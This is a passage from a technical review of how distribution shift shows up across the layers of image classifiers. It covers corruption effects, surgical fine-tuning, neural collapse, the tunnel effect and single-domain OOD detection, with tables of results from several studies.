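An older experiment found large effects of corruption at both ends of a network. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) compared the activations of a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images with its activations on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version. They summarised each set by its means and variances and measured the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the cost of moving one distribution onto the other. For a single channel with Gaussian activations, this is

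$$W_2^2 = (\mu_s-\mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2$$

where $s$ refers to clean images and $t$ to corrupted ones. Averaged over corruptions, the distance was largest in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the size of the grid between stages.

The late shift has practical consequences. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the mean and variance from the training images. When Schneider and colleagues recomputed these values from the corrupted images, without retraining any weights, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. They conclude that the corrupted images' features still contain much of the information needed for classification, but shifted and rescaled. The correction works only when many images share the same kind of shift. On a mix of all the corruptions and severities, it reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

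These are differences between whole sets of images, not scores for single images, and the experiment does not compare corruptions with new classes. It shows that corruption changes late layers considerably, but not that a detector would work better on those layers than on others.

### How a corruption can show at both ends

Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so both change the responses of edge-detecting filters near the input. The final features can also change, for at least two reasons.

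One is that the network may carry information about the corruption all the way through. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, offer a simple model of this for CLIP. In a two-class problem, an image's features consist of a class signal $\mu$, $d_{irr}$ irrelevant features such as background, a shift $\delta$ common to all corrupted images, and $d_{noise}$ dimensions of random noise. The last two grow with the severity $s$. The network rescales the whole vector to length 1, so the parts compete for a fixed total. With many images, the variance between the class means approaches

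$$V_{inter} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{irr} + s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + s^2 d_{noise}}$$

Suppose $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 4$, $d_{irr} = 4$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 6$ and $d_{noise} = 2$. The class signal makes up half of the total without corruption, a quarter at severity 1 and a tenth at severity 2. The common shift's share rises from zero to 37.5% and then 60%. Corruption therefore makes images harder to classify and also gives them a shared feature that a detector could use.

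The model is highly simplified, but it matches what Bao and colleagues measured on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The variance between classes fell as corruption severity increased, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.98 across 76 combinations of corruption and severity.

Other networks also retain information about image quality in their final features. *Robust-GCD* (2026) added Gaussian noise to a quarter of a set of CIFAR-100 images and compared the images' features in DINO, a network trained without class labels. The nearest neighbour of every noisy image was another noisy image. Final features can also retain information about the type of camera, as Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* by comparing photographs from smartphones and other cameras. With one CLIP model, 70.0% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from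 the same type of camera as the image, compared with 53.1% for a large transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Training on class labels may remove more of this information, though Ramos and colleagues suspect that the amount of image augmentation in training also matters.

The second reason is that corruption interferes with recognition. *HOLE* (2025) examined how images cluster at layer 11 of a vision transformer, using corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Clean images formed 33 clusters, and images with the strongest Gaussian noise formed 128. Each class broke into small pieces, mostly without merging with other classes, so many noisy images ended up away from their class's main group. Of the four corruptions tested, Gaussian noise disrupted the clusters most and fog least, and the four ranked in the same order by their effect on accuracy.

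A large distance at a late layer can mean that the features still contain a trace of the noise, or that the network has failed to recognise a familiar object. The distance at an early layer is more likely to measure the noise itself.

### Per-layer results in transformers

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested both covariate and semantic shift on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using a score closer to a distance than energy is. At each of four layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The layer's score is the cosine similarity between an image's list and the average list for the class the classifier predicts. If both lists are rescaled to length 1, their squared Euclidean distance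 is 2 minus twice this similarity, so the two measures give the same ranking.

Their per-layer curves cover four datasets:

| Dataset | What it contains | Layers with the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Known classes with corruptions | Earlier |
| ImageNet-R | Known classes in artistic renditions | Final |
| NINCO | New classes | Final |
| Textures | Close-ups of textures, counted as new classes | Earlier |

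ImageNet-C and NINCO fit the common view, but ImageNet-R and Textures show the opposite of what it predicts. Textures is easier to explain because, like other far-OOD sets, it also differs in low-level appearance. ImageNet-R is a serious problem for the common view, since its classes are familiar and its images differ in style. One possible explanation is that paintings, toys and sculptures have little low-level appearance in common, but the classifier often gets them wrong. The score would detect these errors at the final layer, because it compares each image with the class the network predicted.

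Two-dimensional plots of the features show a similar pattern for ImageNet-C. At layers 4 and 7, corrupted images separate from clean ones and cluster by type of corruption, while at the final layer they largely overlap with clean images. The final layer may still be affected, however. Karmacharya and colleagues also labelled the autoencoders' features with a vision-language model, and the labels of the active features fitted OOD images less well than ID images. This gap was larger in later layers.

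For new classes alone, *Mysteries of the Deep* covers more networks. It tested seven types of pretrained image model against four OOD datasets. Most did best at the final layer, and early layers alone were weak, with a few exceptions such as a lower false-positive rate at layer 3 of DINOv2. But its scores are based on confidence. To score an early layer, it passes that layer's features through the network's own final classification or projection step, which is meant for final-layer features. This puts early layers at a disadvantage, so the results are good evidence against using early layers this way but weaker evidence against measuring distances there.

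### Movement, separation and changed predictions

These experiments seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Schneider and colleagues measured how far corruption moves the features, while Guglielmo and Masana measured how well a score separates shifted images from ordinary ones. A detector's AUROC doesn't measure whether the classifier's prediction changes, which is a third question.

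Movement and separation differ because separation also depends on how much ordinary images vary. Suppose a score follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ for ordinary images, and corruption raises every score by $d$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If an early layer's score moves by 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.25, its AUROC is 99.8%. If a late layer's score moves by 6 and has a standard deviation of 6, its AUROC is only 76%, even though it moved six times as far. A late layer can therefore show a large shift, as in ResNet-50, and still be the worse place for a detector.

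Some common measures of change can miss a shift in a layer's activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, compares clean and corrupted activations at each layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the average from each set of activations and then compares how the images are arranged relative to each other. If fog added the same vector to every image's features, the subtraction would remove it and CKA would indicate a perfect match. A distance from the clean training data could still flag every foggy image at that layer.

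Features can also change a lot without changing the prediction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared the final-layer features of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, before and after altering the input image. Writing a misleading answer on the image reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered features to 0.866 in one setting, but the model kept its original answer in about 81% of trials. Shifting the image sideways or vertically left the similarity at about 0.99, yet for 16.8% of images at least one such shift changed the answer.

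How well feature movement predicts errors depends on the corruption. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) found that feature movement tracked changes in the decision score fairly well under JPEG compression and reduced resolution. Motion blur changed the most predictions, but the correlation was only moderate. Schneider and colleagues could predict ResNet-50's accuracy from their Wasserstein distance to within 1 or 2 percentage points when they fitted the relationship on the same corruption, but the error grew to 5 to 15 points when they fitted it on another corruption of the same general kind.

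## Retraining and probing single layers under shift

The experiments so far measured how a network's activations respond to shifted images. Researchers can also change one part of the network and see whether its accuracy recovers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block at a time on a small labelled sample of shifted images while keeping the rest frozen. If retraining the first block restores accuracy, the problem presumably lies near the input.

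### Which block to retrain

The shifts they tested fall into three groups. In the first, the images are corrupted. In the second, the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, the "vegetables" class in Entity-30 contains different vegetables in training and at test. In the third, the relation between image and label changes. CIFAR-Flip keeps the CIFAR-10 images unchanged and renumbers the classes, so class 0 becomes class 9 and so on.

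| Dataset | No retraining | All layers retrained | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Entity-30 (new subgroups) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip (changed labels) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |

Retraining the last layer also worked best on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to label hair as blond or not blond. Hair colour is correlated with gender in the training photographs but not in the shifted ones.

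The advantage of retraining one block over retraining the whole network is mostly small, and on CIFAR-10-C it shrank as the number of labelled images grew. More interestingly, the best block to retrain moved from the input towards the output as the shift did.

Lee, Chen and colleagues also damaged a network directly by adding noise to the weights of one block, then retrained each block in turn. With noise in the first of three blocks, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 68.8% for the second block and 33.7% for the last layer. But with noise in the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% and 91.8%). So finding the best part to retrain doesn't always reveal which part was damaged.

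The result for corruptions partly carries over to adaptation without labels. One experiment on CIFAR-10-C adjusted the network to give confident, consistent predictions across altered copies of each test image. When the adjustments accumulated from image to image, changing only the first layer gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for changing all layers. When the network was reset to its original weights after every image, changing only the first layer gave 69.0%, compared with 71.7% for changing all layers. Some of the first layer's advantage may therefore come from limiting accumulated damage to the other layers rather than from where the corruption acts.

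### Hospital and satellite images

Two of their datasets contain naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images from several hospitals, whose equipment and processing differ. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and the shifted images come from Africa. The network was a CLIP vision transformer, whose embedding layer turns image patches into vectors before the first attention block. The labelled sample had only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW.

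| Retrained part | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee, Chen and colleagues attribute the hospital result to differences in lighting, which affect the input, and the satellite result to differences in the shape and spacing of buildings, which are higher-level features. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after choosing the datasets, and nobody varied the lighting or the buildings separately.

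The hospital result also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The figures above are for stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a common alternative, the network already reached 96.2% on the new hospital before any retraining, and every choice of layers ended between 95.0% and 96.9%. With so little room for improvement, these results give little evidence about which layers to retrain. The satellite result held up better with AdamW, where retraining the last three blocks gave 46.1% and retraining the embedding layer gave 41.8%. In a larger transformer, however, retraining everything was about as good as retraining the last three blocks (52.9% and 52.4%).

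### The two-layer argument

A small network shows why the right layer might depend on the shift. Let

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

where the matrix $B$ is the first layer, the vector $v$ is the last layer, and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network fits the original data perfectly, so $y = v^\top\phi(Bx)$.

Now suppose a corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix $A$, so $x' = Ax$, and leaves the label alone. Replacing the first layer by $B' = BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly:

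$$v^\top\phi(B'x') = v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^\top\phi(Bx) = y$$

Changing only the last layer can fail. Suppose $A = -I$, which reverses the sign of every pixel value, and $Bx$ has only positive entries for the original images. Then $Bx'$ has only negative entries, so $\phi(Bx') = 0$ and the output is zero for every image, whatever $v$ is.

Suppose the change is at the output, so the images stay the same but the labels become $y' = ty$. Replacing $v$ with $tv$ corrects for the change. Changing only the first layer can fail. For example, suppose $t = -1$, the original labels are all positive, and $v$ has only positive entries. The required outputs are then negative, but $v^\top\phi(B'x)$ can't be negative for any $B'$.

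Lee, Chen and colleagues also prove that retraining both layers can do worse than retraining only the first. The simplest case has one hidden unit and no $\phi$, so $f(x) = v\,(b\cdot x)$. The shifted data mix familiar images with images that vary in new directions, and the labelled sample is too small to cover all the familiar directions. Gradient descent changes $b$ only by adding multiples of the sample images, so $b\cdot x_s$ stays the same for a familiar image $x_s$ at right angles to all of them. If $v$ changes, the output $v\,(b\cdot x_s)$, which was correct, becomes wrong. Retraining only the first layer avoids this because $v$ stays fixed.

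These results show what can happen in cases chosen to make one layer fail. The matrix $A$ covers blur and some brightness changes, but not random noise, which differs from image to image and so has no fixed inverse for the first layer to learn.

### Repair and detection

The common view is about which layers' distances detect a shift, and the best layer to retrain may be a different one. The clearest case is CIFAR-Flip, whose images are the same as CIFAR-10's and so produce the same activations at every layer. A distance-based detector would be at chance at every layer, but retraining the last layer fixes the problem.

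In the sign-reversal example, retraining the last layer can't help, because its input is zero for every corrupted image. But those zeros make the corruption easy to detect from the last layer's input, as long as ordinary images have features well away from zero.

More recent work on robots also suggests that distance is a poor guide to repair. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They retrained each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. Changes in appearance required the most movement in the vision encoder, and reworded instructions required the most in the language component, which fits the pattern from image classifiers. They then tried to predict these costs without retraining. Ranking regions by the cosine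 distance between average activations before and after the shift gave a median rank correlation of only 0.40 with the measured costs. A more elaborate score, which also used gradients, reached 0.91. (Each correlation covers only three to six regions, so single values are coarse.)

The best layer to repair also depends on more than the kind of shift. Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, adapted one block of a ResNet-18 at a time without labels, and found that the best block could change with the training objective even when the shift stayed the same. When Syed and colleagues combined several shifts, putting all the trainable parameters in the region with the highest cost gave 56.1% success in one robot model, compared with 62.4% for spreading them evenly. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested all 35 ways to retrain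 three of a classifier's seven layer groups, and concludes that claims about layer selection need this kind of exhaustive comparison. Lee, Chen and colleagues tried every block of their convolutional networks, but their comparison for Camelyon17 and FMoW leaves out the transformer's middle blocks.

None of the conditions in the surgical fine-tuning experiments contains unseen classes, either. Entity-30 comes closest, since a type of vegetable missing from training is new to the network, but "vegetables" is still the correct label. A classifier with only bus and car labels could not label a bicycle correctly, however its existing layers were retrained. Surgical fine-tuning therefore bears only on the covariate-shift half of the common view.

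### A measure that points to the late layers

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, report what looks like the opposite result, that the penultimate layer is *more* sensitive to shift than the layers before it. Their measure starts from the average squared distance between the features of two sets of images at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{dist}_\ell(D_1,D_2) = \frac{1}{|D_1||D_2|}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert f_\ell(x_i) - f_\ell(x_j)\big\rVert_2^2$$

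where $x_i$ comes from $D_1$ and $x_j$ from $D_2$. For a group $g$, such as blond men, they compare training images with test images and divide by the distance among the training images themselves:

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(D_{train,g},\,D_{test,g})}{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(D_{train,g},\,D_{train,g})}\right|$$

A sensitivity of 0 means that test images lie as far from the training images as the training images lie from each other.

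In CelebA, the minority groups had low sensitivity at intermediate layers and much higher sensitivity at the penultimate layer. The difference was smaller for majority groups. Uselis and Oh report similar results for input noise, using a ResNet-18 and the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The CelebA result is strange evidence about covariate shift because the measure compares blond men with blond men. The proportions of the groups change between training and test, but blond men need not look any different. The network did, however, train on one set of photographs and not the other. A large sensitivity could mean that it memorised its few blond men and represents new ones differently. Uselis and Oh suggest memorisation as a possible reason for the last layer's poor performance on such groups. In a detector, this would cause false alarms on ordinary images from rare groups. The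 results for input noise are more relevant to which layers show covariate shift.

### Probing earlier layers

In their main experiments, Uselis and Oh used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays frozen. They scored CelebA by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A probe on the penultimate layer reached 56.0% and one on the best earlier layer reached 82.0%, both trained on the original training data. On Waterbirds, where bird type is correlated with the background, the figures were 79.4% and 87.1%.

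These probes never trained on shifted data, but Uselis and Oh used shifted data to choose the layer. The gap nearly disappeared when the probes trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. On CelebA, the penultimate layer then reached 88.6% and the best earlier layer 89.7%. So the penultimate layer still contained nearly all the information needed to classify hair colour, but a probe trained on the biased data didn't learn to use it. This fits Lee, Chen and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer on balanced data works best for CelebA.

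For corruptions, the earlier layers' advantage was smaller but also held when the probes were trained on corrupted images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, probes reached 75.3% on layer 6 of 8 and 69.9% on layer 8. Layer 6 has eight times as many features, but reducing both layers to 512 dimensions left most of the gap (74.6% and 69.9%).

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found a related pattern in 15 vision transformers. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five corruptions. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to probe moved earlier in the network, and its advantage over the final layer's output grew. Among models of the same size, this advantage was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points on three of the corruptions for an ordinary supervised transformer, but at most 0.5 for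 DINOv3, a more recent model trained on far more images. These figures are upper bounds because the comparison used test accuracy to pick both the layer and the component within it.

A layer can register a corruption and still separate the classes, so the advantage of earlier layers in classifying corrupted images doesn't mean that they fail to register the corruption. In the invented example of buses and cars, the two classes differed only in the first channel, and fog moved only the second. A probe that reads the first channel would label the foggy bus correctly, while the bus's Mahalanobis distance of 4 shows that the image has shifted.

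### How both findings can hold

Part of the conflict comes from how the measures treat ordinary variation. Let $V_{train}$ and $V_{test}$ be the average squared distances of each set's features from their own mean, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two means. Expanding the squares in Uselis and Oh's formula gives

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \frac{\big|\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + V_{test} - V_{train}\,\big|}{2\,V_{train}}$$

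The denominator adds up the variation in all channels, including those the shift doesn't affect. Mahalanobis distance instead scales each direction by its own variation. The two can therefore rank layers differently, as in this extension of the invented example, where fog moves one channel and leaves the spread unchanged:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the two channels | 4 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
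| Movement in the second channel | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| AUROC from the second channel | 99.8% | 92.1% |

The late layer's sensitivity is twice the early layer's, but fog is easier to detect at the early layer. The early layer's sensitivity is low because its first channel varies a lot for reasons unrelated to fog. The AUROC figures assume Gaussian features.

Real networks tend to have the same imbalance. Uselis and Oh found that even corrupted CIFAR images of the same class were most tightly clustered, relative to the gaps between classes, at the penultimate layer, a pattern known as neural collapse. If training images cluster there too, a test image that moves even part of the way towards another class moves far relative to the spread of its own class. The formula can also miss a shift entirely, because the numerator is zero if corruption moves the features but shrinks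 their spread by the same amount.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Uselis and Oh also compared each feature's distribution on clean and corrupted images using total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap and doesn't depend on their scale. Intermediate layers were again generally less affected than the last one. But this comparison treats every feature at every position in the image separately. Suppose noise shifts each of 100 early features by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Each feature alone would give an AUROC of about 56%, but if the features vary independently, their average would give 92%. Neighbouring positions do not vary independently, so the real gain would be smaller, but a detector that averages over positions could still work well at a layer where single features barely change.

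The late layers may also amplify some shifts. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images whose shape, texture and colour they could vary independently. Training a network to classify one of these attributes made that attribute easier to read from its upper layers than before training. The other attributes became harder to read but did not vanish, and in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, they became harder to read with each successive upper layer. When two attributes predicted the label equally well, the networks strongly favoured one of them, for example colour over shape.

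A hair-colour classifier can likewise come to rely on gender, because gender and hair colour are correlated in its training data. Gender doesn't determine the correct label, so it counts as a covariate attribute, but the network would amplify it as if it did. If this is right, changes in cues that the classifier uses should be most visible late in the network, while changes in cues it has learned to ignore should fade with depth. A detector at the penultimate layer could then miss a harmless change of background but still react strongly to a covariate shift that misleads the classifier.

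## Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Suppose every training photograph in the bus-and-car example came from one roadside camera. The camera's colour cast and grain appear in every picture, so they can't help a classifier tell buses from cars, and training doesn't favour features that respond to them. If the late layers stop responding to them, a distance measured in those layers could fail to detect a change of camera.

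In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in classifiers trained on a single domain, or kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. They applied eight detectors to such classifiers. When set to catch 95% of images from entirely different domains, four of the eight wrongly flagged more than half of the ordinary images. Their explanation draws on earlier findings about how late layers compress features.

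### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues first described neural collapse, the tendency of each class's penultimate features to cluster tightly late in training, in 2020. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, and Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, both build detectors on it. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\mu$ for the overall mean, $\Sigma_{within}$ for the covariance of features around their own class mean, and $C$ for the number of classes. As training continues,

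$$\Sigma_{within} \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The class means also end up equally far from the overall mean. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. The weight vector used to compute each class's logit comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean, so the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

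The means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ dimensions. A fully collapsed bus-and-car classifier would map every training image to one of two points in its penultimate layer, however many features that layer has.

Real networks only approach this state, but the trend starts early in training. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin found that by epoch 50 a score based on this geometry detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for the highest class probability. The clusters were less pronounced in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

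Theory also gives a reason to expect collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best possible solutions for such networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. Training may not reach these solutions, however, and the proof covers only training images, whereas a detector depends on where the network maps images from another camera or class.

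### The tunnel effect

Layers before the penultimate one can also collapse, though usually less completely. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe at every layer of several networks. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. Over the remaining layers, the features of images in the same class moved closer together, and the class centres moved apart. The number of directions in which the features varied appreciably fell to about the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call the first part of the network the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

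The tunnel removes information that would be useful for other tasks. Probes trained to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes from the same networks' features usually did best on the last layer before the tunnel.

In a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 20, about the same relative depth as the layer Abdelzad and colleagues selected for detection in their 44-layer ResNet. In VGG networks, however, the layer they selected was much closer to the input than the tunnel's start was, so these results don't show that detectors generally work best just before the tunnel.

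Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 networks using 8,604 linear probes. For each network, the researchers found the layer whose features gave the highest accuracy on a new dataset and calculated how much of that accuracy remained at the penultimate layer. Every network trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel. Most of the eight widely used ImageNet networks they tested had none, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones.

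The number of training classes had the largest effect on retained accuracy. Going from 10 to 100 classes greatly weakened the tunnel even when the number of training images stayed at 10,000. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised retained accuracy from 64.26% to 78.41% on average. Higher-resolution images also raised it, but greater depth lowered it, from 89.19% in an 11-layer VGG network to 69.41% in a 17-layer one. Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and that with enough diversity there is no tunnel.

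The loss function also matters. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that networks with a softmax output can learn features whose rank is well below the number of classes, depending on the size of the logits, and that changing the softmax temperature changes how low the rank gets.

A classifier trained on six tissue types from one kind of microscope slide has few classes and little variety within them. These findings suggest it should have a long tunnel, but the findings come from probes and do not directly measure how well distances detect either kind of shift.

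### Why training drops the domain

Yang and colleagues start by splitting the covariance of the final features $z$ into two parts. With $p_c$ the share of training images in class $c$,

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\Sigma_{between}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid y=c\big]}_{\Sigma_{within}}$$

The between-class part covers at most $C-1$ directions. If the within-class part shrinks towards zero, the 2,048 final features of a six-class ResNet-50 vary almost entirely along five directions.

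A linear model shows why training might shrink a direction that encodes the camera. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the image be $x = ya + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is nuisance variation unrelated to the label. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x})\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2\big)$$

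The second term, known as weight decay, penalises large weights. Responding to any direction other than $a$ increases the penalty and provides no information about the label, so the best $A$ responds only to $a$. If a new camera then adds a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, the features don't move, because $A\delta = 0$. (This assumes that the nuisance variation along $a$ is unrelated to the rest. Otherwise the network could use the other directions to cancel noise.)

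The argument depends on weight decay. If no training image varies along $\delta$, the classification loss never changes the network's response to $\delta$, so only weight decay shrinks it from its starting value. Yang and colleagues list other factors that may have the same effect in deep networks, including augmentations such as random colour changes, which train the network to ignore style.

They call the result domain-sensitivity collapse, and they prove a theorem about when it defeats a detector. Let $P$ project features onto the main class directions, and let $P_\perp$ project onto everything else. The theorem's conditions are:

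- Ordinary features have little energy outside the class directions, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp z\rVert^2 \le \tau^2$ for a small $\tau$.
- The same bound holds for OOD features.
- Along the class directions, OOD and ordinary features differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

Then the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances $S$ satisfy

$$W_1\big(S(z_{ID}),\,S(z_{OOD})\big) \le L\varepsilon + 4L\tau^2, \qquad L \le 1$$

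where $W_1$ is a Wasserstein distance. A similar bound covers scores computed from the logits.

The theorem's conditions already assume most of its conclusion. They require images from another domain to be represented almost as ordinary images are, so no distance will separate the two by much. Training on one domain may make this more likely, but the theorem doesn't show that it happens. Yang and colleagues present the bound as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that it is tight.

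The exponent in the bound also appears to be wrong. Suppose ordinary features lie exactly in the class directions and have nearest-neighbour distances close to zero, while OOD features are the same except for a component of size 0.1 outside those directions. The scores then differ by about 0.1, but with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ the bound allows only 0.04. Using the term proportional to $\tau$ from the first step of the proof would fix this without changing the general argument.

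A more serious limitation is that the bound measures the gap between scores in absolute units, not relative to the spread of ordinary scores, and training may have shrunk that spread too.

### Shrinking a direction and losing it

Suppose one feature responds to the camera. Its standard deviation among ordinary images is 0.5, and a new camera shifts it by 3. That feature contributes $3^2/0.5^2 = 36$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is easy to detect. If further training shrinks the feature a hundredfold, the standard deviation becomes 0.005 and the shift 0.03, but the contribution is still 36.

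This holds for any invertible linear map $B$, because the covariance changes along with the features. With $d$ the difference from the class mean,

$$(Bd)^\top(B\Sigma B^\top)^{-1}(Bd) = d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$$

Detectors often add a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix is safe to invert. The table shows the effect of adding 0.01.

| | Standard deviation | Shift | Squared distance | With 0.01 added to the variance |
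|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinking | 0.5 | 3 | 36 | 34.6 |
| After shrinking | 0.005 | 0.03 | 36 | 0.09 |

Shrinking the feature does not by itself stop Mahalanobis distance from detecting the new camera. The constant hardly matters before the feature shrinks, but afterwards it makes the new camera undetectable. Noise with a variance of 0.01 would do the same if it entered after the shrinkage, as would setting the feature to exactly zero, which, unlike shrinkage, is not an invertible map.

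Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, doesn't rescale directions, so the shrinkage makes it less sensitive to the new camera. If an image lies 0.5 from its nearest neighbour in the other features, the new camera raises the distance to 3.04 before the shrinkage but only to 0.5009 after it.

Yang and colleagues' argument that Mahalanobis distance fails relies on regularisation. They add a constant $\lambda$ to the variances and show that the directions outside the class subspace then contribute at most $\lVert P_\perp(z-\mu_c)\rVert^2/\lambda$, which is small only if $\lambda$ is large compared with the numerator. That can easily happen. In their classifier of colon tissue, the total within-class variance is 0.0067, or about 0.000003 per direction on average, so even a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 would be about thirty times the average variance.

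In their previous paper, *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the information disappears. They assume that training keeps as little information about the image as it can while still predicting the label, and prove that the features $z$ then have zero mutual information with the domain features $x_d$ ($I(x_d; z) = 0$). This would be a loss of information and not just shrinkage, because rescaling a feature by a non-zero constant doesn't change its mutual information with anything.

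Mutual information is an average over the training distribution. If the camera never changes during training, any network's features have zero mutual information with it, even if they copy the camera's colour cast. Those features would still change with a new camera. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly. Good detection of other domains shows that the features retain some information about the domain, but poor detection is inconclusive because the detector may fail to use that information.

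### Eight datasets

To test the newer theory, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights on each of eight single-domain datasets, holding out about a third of the classes. They measured how many directions the final features use by the effective rank,

$$r_{eff} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the effective rank is $k$.

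The OOD images came from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so FPR95 here is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share of variance | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, nearest neighbour | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
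| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.67% | 13.26% | 70.74% |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.65% | 31.54% | 79.23% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.69% | 31.37% | 50.09% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.34% | 14.88% | 15.78% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.22% | 62.75% | 62.92% |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.17% | 33.91% | 34.11% |
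| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.49% | 31.77% | 35.04% |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.54% | 60.39% | 70.60% |

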